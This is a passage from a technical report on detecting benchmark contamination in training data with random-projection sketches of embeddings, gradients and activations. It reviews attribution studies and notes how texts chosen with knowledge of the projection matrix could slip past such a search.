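If only a few coordinates are outliers, there are two ways to postpone the decision. The first is to store their original values with the sketch. Coordinate i contributes xᵢr to the sketch, where r is the i-th column of R, so Rx − (1 − s)xᵢr is exactly the sketch of x with coordinate i multiplied by s.

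The second is to delete the coordinate by removing the part of each sketch that points along r. As with the common component, the remainder behaves like a Gaussian sketch with one fewer coordinate. This needs no stored values and would also work for the fixed direction of a massive first token. However, it also removes any useful information in the coordinate, whereas standardizing keeps the coordinate at a normal scale.

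### Norms that carry information

If an embedding model doesn't scale its vectors to norm 1, the norm can reflect properties of the text. For example, an average of token vectors has a large norm when the vectors point in similar directions and a small norm when they partly cancel out. Two texts with the same average direction have a cosine of 1 even if the token vectors are much more closely aligned in one text than in the other.

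The evidence that norms help is mixed. Feng and Watanabe trained a version of Contriever to use documents' norms, and it ranked search results better with them than without. Parupudi tested existing models without retraining them and found no such benefit. The raw dot product was the worst of the 19 measures, with a correlation 0.152 lower than the cosine's on the nine crowded models and 0.019 lower on the others. Scaling all vectors to norm 1 barely changed the advantage of the better measures, so that advantage did not come from the norms.

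The tasks explain much of the difference. Parupudi's datasets mostly test whether two short texts are similar or equivalent, and Feng and Watanabe found no benefit from norms in such tasks either.

Cosine similarity ignores the norm, but it can still vary with a word's frequency when the meaning stays the same. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) compared vectors for the same word used in the same sense. The cosine was about 0.01 lower for each doubling of the word's frequency, so it would be about 0.1 lower for a word 1,000 times as common as another, which is the difference between a clear match at 0.95 and a borderline one at 0.85. The result applies to single words, and averaging over a long text may weaken the effect.

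Cosine similarity ignores a vector's norm, so if the norm carries useful information, the choice of measure discards it. An auditor can test for this by planting duplicates and ranking them with full vectors, once by cosine alone and once with the norm as a second criterion. If the norm improves the ranking, the auditor can store it with each sketch.

### Cosines that training leaves arbitrary

For some models, training doesn't determine the cosines between vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves this for a simple type of recommendation system. The system learns a vector for every user and every item, such as a film, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

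Multiplying one coordinate of every item vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every user vector by 10 leaves all the predictions unchanged. But it changes the cosines between items:

| User | Item 1 | Item 2 | User · item 1 | Cosine of items 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| (0.1, 1) | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 2 | 0.98 |
| (10, 1) | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, −1) | 2 | −0.98 |

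Training uses a penalty to avoid overfitting. If that penalty depends only on the products of the user and item vectors, all these rows are equally good. When there are as many coordinates as items, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. If training instead penalizes the sizes of the user and item vectors separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those unique cosines are the best measure of similarity.

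They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. Three moderate rescalings of the same solution gave very different cosines between the items. They tested only linear models, but they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties.

Bouhsine (2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*) accepts the mathematics but blames the training objective, not the cosine. If training keeps the item vectors at norm 1, a coordinate generally can't be rescaled without breaking that constraint. Scaling the vectors to norm 1 after training doesn't help, because the rescaling has already changed their directions. Steck and colleagues also list training on the cosine as a remedy, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

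However, Bouhsine's proof wrongly assumes that rescaling always changes the norm of at least one vector. The vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are a counterexample. Multiplying their first coordinates by √1.5 and their second coordinates by √0.5 leaves both norms at 1 but raises the cosine from 0 to 0.5. Rescaling is very unlikely to preserve every norm in a large and varied collection, so the practical conclusion still holds.

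The argument therefore barely applies to the usual text embedding models, which are trained on cosines. It matters more for activations from inside a language model, because ordinary language-model training does not reward useful cosines between them. But a well-defined cosine is not necessarily informative. E5-Mistral-7B was trained on cosines, and its vectors are still crowded together.

A sketch preserves whatever cosines training produced, so comparing sketched values with full ones can't reveal whether those cosines are partly arbitrary. The auditor can start by checking whether the training objective used cosines or raw dot products. If the model is small, the auditor could also train it twice from different random starting points. If both versions predict equally well but give the same pairs of texts very different cosines, the cosines are partly arbitrary. The auditor can then use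 a different embedding model or rescale the coordinates, though rescaling again requires the full vectors.

### Texts chosen with knowledge of R

In all the cases so far, the sketch did its job. It can fail when someone who knows R chooses the texts.

Take q = 256, d = 4,096 and a benchmark item whose vector x has norm 1. The vector has two perpendicular parts, a hidden part h, which R sends to zero, and a visible part v, which determines the sketch. The visible part holds on average 256/4,096, or a sixteenth, of the squared norm. Anyone who knows R can compute both parts and combine them differently:

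| Chosen vector | True cosine with x | Sketched cosine with x |
|---|---|---|
| h − 0.2v | 0.95 | −1 |
| v − h | −0.875 | 1 |

The first vector belongs to a near-duplicate that the search would never find, and the second is a false alarm with the highest possible score. Either error is extremely unlikely when the vector is chosen before the random matrix, but these vectors were chosen after it.

An attacker can change the vector only by changing the text, and may find no readable text that has the required embedding and still reveals the benchmark item. A simpler attack uses trial and error. An attacker could write 1,000 paraphrases of an item, all with a true cosine of 0.76, sketch them and keep the one with the lowest sketched cosine. If the sketching errors were independent, the lowest cosine would be about 0.66, which is below a threshold of 0.70. Similar paraphrases have similar errors,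 so the actual reduction would be smaller.

The same thing can happen without bad intent. Suppose a developer filters synthetic training data with 256-coordinate sketches and a threshold of 0.80. About 1 percent of the duplicates with a true cosine of 0.85 get through. If an auditor then searches the filtered data with the same matrix R and threshold, the search finds none of these duplicates, because their sketch cosines under R are all below 0.80. A search with a new matrix would find about 99 percent of them.

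Drawing a new random matrix R restores the guarantee because the texts are fixed before R exists. The auditor can draw R after the developer has finalized the training set, but needs the full vectors to apply it. A stored index has to keep the same matrix for years, so that matrix must stay secret. As long as the people who write the texts learn nothing about R, their choices are independent of it and the usual probabilities apply.

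The random seed and the raw sketches have to be secret too. Anyone with the seed can regenerate the matrix, and someone who has the sketches of 4,096 texts and can compute their embeddings can normally solve for R with linear algebra. Search results reveal less, but an attacker who can submit many texts and see their scores will gradually learn which changes to a text lower its score.

The privacy system that Yao and colleagues built also relies on a secret matrix. The attackers in their experiments know the system uses random projection but see only its written answers. The researchers exclude attempts to reconstruct the matrix, so their experiments don't show how long such a matrix would stay secret, or how well texts written with knowledge of R would evade a search.

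To test for this failure, an auditor can search the same full vectors with the old matrix and with several new ones. Duplicates that nearly every new matrix finds and the old one misses suggest that someone used the old matrix to select the texts, whether deliberately or not. A small random sample of the corpus would probably contain none of these duplicates, so the test should cover the data most likely to contain leaks, such as a complete post-training set.

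## What sketched gradients and activations show in training-data attribution

Training-data attribution tries to trace a model's output back to the training texts that caused it. Researchers already sketch vectors from inside language models for this purpose and search hundreds of millions of them, so their work is the closest practical evidence on whether such sketches could find contamination. But they mostly sketch gradients rather than embeddings, and they look for texts that influenced the model, which need not be duplicates. A duplicate can also have little influence, since deleting one of 1,000 copies of a benchmark item from a corpus barely changes the model.

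### Gradients and influence scores

A model's loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts it. The gradient of the loss has one coordinate for each parameter, and each coordinate is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. A per-example gradient is the gradient of the loss on a single text.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient of its loss is (3, 4) on a training text and (4, 3) on a benchmark item. A training step on the text moves the parameters against the text's gradient, so a step size of 0.01 changes them by (−0.03, −0.04). The loss on the benchmark item then changes by about 4×(−0.03) + 3×(−0.04) = −0.24, which is the negative of the step size times the dot product of the two gradients, 24. The dot product is therefore the simplest influence score, since it estimates how much one training step on the text lowers the model's loss on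 the item.

Influence functions estimate how the loss on the item would change if the developer retrained the model without the text. Besides the two gradients, they use a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change.

### Why researchers sketch gradients

*TRAK* (2023) describes an early attribution method that relied on random projection. The software computes the gradient for each training example, multiplies it by a matrix of normal draws or random signs, and calculates the scores from the resulting sketches. For a model with 300 million weights and sketches of 1,024 coordinates, the matrix would take up more than a terabyte, so the software generates the entries as needed and never stores them.

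*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method, TrackStar, to a model with 8 billion parameters and its entire training set of 365 million passages. At two bytes per coordinate, the full gradients would take nearly 6 million terabytes. Sketches of 65,536 coordinates each take 48 terabytes in total, and the researchers can reuse them for every later query.

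Sketches can reproduce gradient dot products well even when they are much shorter than the gradients. Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, compared sketched and full dot products for 4,096 pairs of texts on GPT-2, a small language model. With a fast projection to 8,192 coordinates, the correlation was 0.98, although correlation is a weak test for rare large errors.

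### Texts with large gradients

Gradient norms differ a lot between texts. TrackStar, for example, sums the gradients of all tokens in a passage, so longer passages tend to have larger gradients. Chang and colleagues note that, without normalization, examples with unusually large gradients appear among the top results for many queries. TrackStar therefore scales every sketch to norm 1 and ranks by cosine.

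Cosine similarity favors texts that affect the benchmark item strongly relative to their overall effect on the model. Unlike a dot product, it does not directly predict the change in loss.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, measured the difference on classifiers. For each test example, they looked up the most similar training example and checked whether it belonged to the class that the model had predicted. The average success rates were:

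| Vectors compared | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the last hidden layer | 57.9% | 88.8% |
| Activations of all hidden layers | 63.0% | 87.1% |
| Gradients | 70.1% | 99.6% |

These vectors were not sketched, so projection errors can't explain the gap. The gap arises because dot products grow with vector length, with or without sketching. A duplicate should at least belong to the same class as the original, so a measure that often picks examples from other classes is unlikely to find duplicates.

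In contamination checks, the dot product of gradients would also give some of the lowest scores to the leaked items that the model has memorized best. When a model has memorized a text, it predicts nearly every token correctly, so the loss is already low and its gradient is close to zero. Cosine similarity avoids this problem as long as the tiny gradient still has a meaningful direction.

Small candidate sets can hide an attribution method's weaknesses. Chang and colleagues used the method from *TRAK* to find sentences that state a given fact. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The method scored 0.401 with 300 other sentences per query, but 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute this largely to the lack of normalization and to the quantity whose gradient the method computes.

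### Do influential texts contain what the model learned?

TrackStar beat the other methods at finding influential texts. Chang and colleagues measured influence by training the finished model for one more step on each retrieved text and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose. But BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, was better at finding passages that state the fact.

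Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influential texts have the property that the model learned from them. They trained GPT-2-type models with 125 million or 356 million parameters on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, as follows:

1. They removed all the sentences they could find that had a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun or two names linked by a fact.
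2. They trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, then kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
3. They searched 5 million training sentences for the ten most influential ones per question and counted how many had the property.

All three influence methods compressed the gradient of each weight matrix to 64 × 64 numbers and compared the results by cosine, so that outlier gradients would not dominate. Gradient similarity uses no curvature. TrackStar estimates the curvature from the sketches, while K-FAC estimates it separately for each layer at full size. For the grammatical properties, each query was a pair of sentences like "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and the ranking used the difference between their scores. In the largest model, the share of the top ten with the right property was:

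| Property | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns (*himself*) | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Words like *ever* and *anymore* | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | Below K-FAC |
| Quantifiers after *there are* | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | Below K-FAC |
| Questions like "Which girls ran?" | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | About the same as K-FAC |

BM25's perfect score on reflexive pronouns is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers identified the relevant sentences by those same words. The second row is based on only 33 questions.

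For facts, the best method reached only 35 percent on one corpus and 26 percent on the other. On Wikipedia, 66 percent of K-FAC's top results mentioned only one of the two names. Such sentences may well have influenced the model, for instance by making a city's name a more probable answer, but in a contamination check they would be false alarms.

Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22 percent of the top results. Most of them mentioned a correct name, so this group overlaps with the 66 percent. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to the normalization. One mention of a name contributes a small part of the gradient in a long passage but most of the gradient in a fragment. Scaling both gradients to norm 1 removes the advantage of long texts and gives one to very short texts. A contamination check that embeds chunks of similar length would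 reduce this effect.

The study doesn't show how much the sketches contributed to the misses, since its main comparison has no unsketched version of the same scores.

### When the score contains an inverse matrix

A score from an influence function has the form g·F⁻¹g′, where g and g′ are the gradients of the training text and the test item, and F is the curvature matrix. The inverse gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat, because there a single text can move the parameters a long way. To save computation, many methods sketch the matrix too and use

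Rg·(RFRᵀ)⁻¹Rg′.

Papers often justify sketching gradients with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lemma is not enough, because preserving the distances between gradients doesn't control the effect of inverting the sketched matrix.

A two-parameter example shows the failure. Suppose F has a curvature of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The gradient (1, 0) has a score of 1/1 = 1 with itself, and (0, 1) has a score of 1/0.01 = 100. If R has the single row (1, 1), both gradients become 1 and F becomes 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. Both scores are then 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so the sketch removes the hundredfold difference between them. With two rows that are not parallel, both scores would be exact.

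The eigenvalues of the curvature matrix F are the curvatures along its own perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. Hu and colleagues prove that a Gaussian sketch preserves these scores exactly if it has at least as many coordinates as F's rank and both gradients lie in the directions that F covers. With fewer coordinates, the percentage error can be arbitrarily large for some such gradients. F is usually built from the training gradients, and in a large model its rank is then close to the number of training examples, so the sketch would have to grow in proportion to the dataset, which defeats its purpose.

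Regularization changes this. It adds a positive number λ to every eigenvalue before the inversion, so that nearly flat directions no longer get enormous weights. The required length then depends on the effective dimension,

d_λ = Σ eᵢ/(eᵢ + λ),

where the eᵢ are the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue much larger than λ counts almost fully, and one much smaller hardly counts. For the eigenvalues 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the contributions are:

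| λ | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 (the rank) |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 4.40 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.51 |

For an error of ε, the sketch needs a number of coordinates proportional to d_λ/ε², plus a term for the failure probability. As with ordinary dot products, ε is multiplied by the sizes of both gradients, here measured by each gradient's unregularized score with itself, so the error can be large relative to a small score.

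In tests on three small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each, the effective dimension was far below the rank for moderate values of λ. Sketches 10 to 100 times as long as the effective dimension came close to the best attribution results. A very large λ makes the sketch look more accurate, but only because it outweighs the curvature, and the attributions get worse. The experiments don't show how fast the eigenvalues shrink in a large language model.

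Benchmark items can introduce another error. If an item was not in the training data, part of its gradient may lie outside the directions that F covers. That part does not affect the true score, but some of it enters the sketched score. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/√q.

A contamination check that compares embeddings by cosine needs no inverse matrix, so it avoids these problems unless an auditor corrects the vectors after the projection instead of before it. TrackStar divides every gradient coordinate by its typical size before the projection, which deals with outlier coordinates, and applies an inverse matrix afterwards. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) explains that the older method from *TRAK* also inverts a matrix built from the sketches.

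The results for "Which girls ran?" fit this warning. K-FAC, which corrects before compressing, did better than gradient similarity, while TrackStar, which in this study corrected only after compressing, did worse. But the two methods also estimate different curvature matrices, and TrackStar weakens whatever the queries have in common, which here may have included the grammatical form it was supposed to find.

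### Choosing layers instead of projecting

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, ran an experiment closer to a contamination check. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 988 prompt-answer pairs from the fine-tuning data of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. For each paraphrase, they used the cosine similarity between gradients to pick out the original from five candidates with similar wording.

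Comparing full gradients identified the original 99.3 percent of the time. In a harder version of the test, the prompt was still paraphrased but the model wrote a new answer, and accuracy fell to 21.8 percent, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing. The answers probably dominated the gradients because they were much longer than the prompts. A check based on such gradients could miss a leaked question that comes with a different solution.

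The researchers also tried using only some of the model's 113 weight matrices. Starting from none, their algorithm repeatedly added the matrix that raised accuracy most. The best selections reached 99.8 percent on paraphrases and about 36 percent on new answers, better than either full gradients or random projections. However, the algorithm chose the matrices by their accuracy on the same examples used to test the selections, which biases the comparison in their favor. On paraphrases, the gain is about five examples out of 988.

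Schioppa had advised against selecting layers. In the GPT-2 experiment, scores from a single layer had a correlation of at most 0.90 with scores from the full gradient, and for the token embedding layer the correlation was only 0.16. The two papers are compatible because one measures agreement with the full gradient and the other measures success at finding the original. Hinterleitner and colleagues also found that random projection reproduced the full gradient's cosines almost perfectly, while selected matrices did not, but the full gradient's cosines weren't the best ones for finding the original.

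The runtime comparison doesn't apply to embeddings. Selection took about 4 hours and random projection more than 900, but the projections had at least 1 percent as many coordinates as the gradient, or about 12 million. The 99.3 percent result came from tests with only five candidates per paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of how well a search through 350 million texts would work.

### Removing duplicates with activations

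Activations have far fewer dimensions than gradients and can be used to find duplicates. In SemDeDup (2023), Amro Abbas and colleagues removed near-identical texts from training data by comparing activations from a language model, rather than vectors from a model trained to produce embeddings.

*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes the same approach for video. The developers grouped the vectors into 10,000 clusters, compared only vectors in the same cluster, and removed about 30 percent of the data. They reused vectors from an earlier filtering step, so deduplication required no extra pass through the embedding model.

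Missed matches matter less in deduplication than in a contamination check, because a pair that ends up in different clusters only leaves a redundant text in the data. Deduplication also keeps one copy from each group of duplicates, so a leaked benchmark item stays in the data. The more common concern is deleting too much. According to *CuraWeb* (2026), existing tools typically apply a fixed cosine threshold such as 0.95. Its own pipeline replaces this with a weighted vote for pairs between 0.90 and 1.00 to avoid losing useful documents.

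### Keeping sketches from the training run

A model computes activations for every text it trains on, and the software normally discards them. If the software averaged one layer's activations over each chunk, sketched the average and stored the result, the developer would have an index of the whole corpus without running an embedding model.

The extra computation would be tiny. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on the hypothetical corpus of 10 billion 200-token chunks takes about six operations per parameter and token, or 10²³ in total. If the model's activations have 4,096 coordinates, averaging and sketching them takes about 3 million operations per chunk, or 3 × 10¹⁶ in total, which is less than a millionth of the training computation. The separate embedding pass that this would replace takes 3 × 10²² operations.

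Gradient sketches are less practical. A token's gradient for a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and a signal that flows backwards through the model. As Sindlinger and colleagues note, training already computes both. Compressing each to 64 numbers before multiplying them would add about 1 percent to the arithmetic for a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096. The storage is what rules it out:

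| Stored for each chunk | Size per chunk | 10 billion chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of one layer, 256 coordinates | 512 bytes | 5.1 TB |
| Gradient of one weight matrix, 64 × 64 | 8 KB | 82 TB |
| Gradients of 224 weight matrices, 64 × 64 each | 1.8 MB | 18,000 TB |

For scores with a regularized inverse matrix, Hu and colleagues prove a guarantee for compressing the two sides separately, but it requires a total length proportional to 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

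None of these studies kept activations from a training run to search for benchmark items. The most basic of several reasons this might not work well is that the model changes during training. Vectors from the first and last weeks come from different models, so their cosine means little even if the texts are identical. The developer could save 100 checkpoints (copies of the model at different times) and compare each chunk's stored vector with benchmark vectors from the nearest checkpoint. For 10,000 benchmark items, that would take a million embeddings, a ten-thousandth of the work of embedding the corpus. But these experiments don't show how far the vectors drift between checkpoints, and vectors from early in training may carry little meaning.

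Activations also have features that affect cosines even between full vectors, such as a shared component, outlier coordinates and an extreme first token. Centering would need a separate average for each checkpoint, and a threshold that works for one checkpoint might not work for the next. Coordinates can only be rescaled before sketching, when the developer may not yet know which ones will become outliers.

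Developers often pack several documents into one sequence when they feed text to the model. Unless the software prevents the model from attending across documents, the activations for one document depend partly on the unrelated document before it. A benchmark item embedded on its own lacks that context, so its cosine similarity with even an exact copy in the training data could be below 1.

Post-training is the easiest place to try this method, because the model already represents text well at the start and changes less during training. However, post-training datasets are small enough for developers to run a proper embedding model on all of them, as NVIDIA did. The method would save the most computation in pre-training, but it is also least certain to work there.
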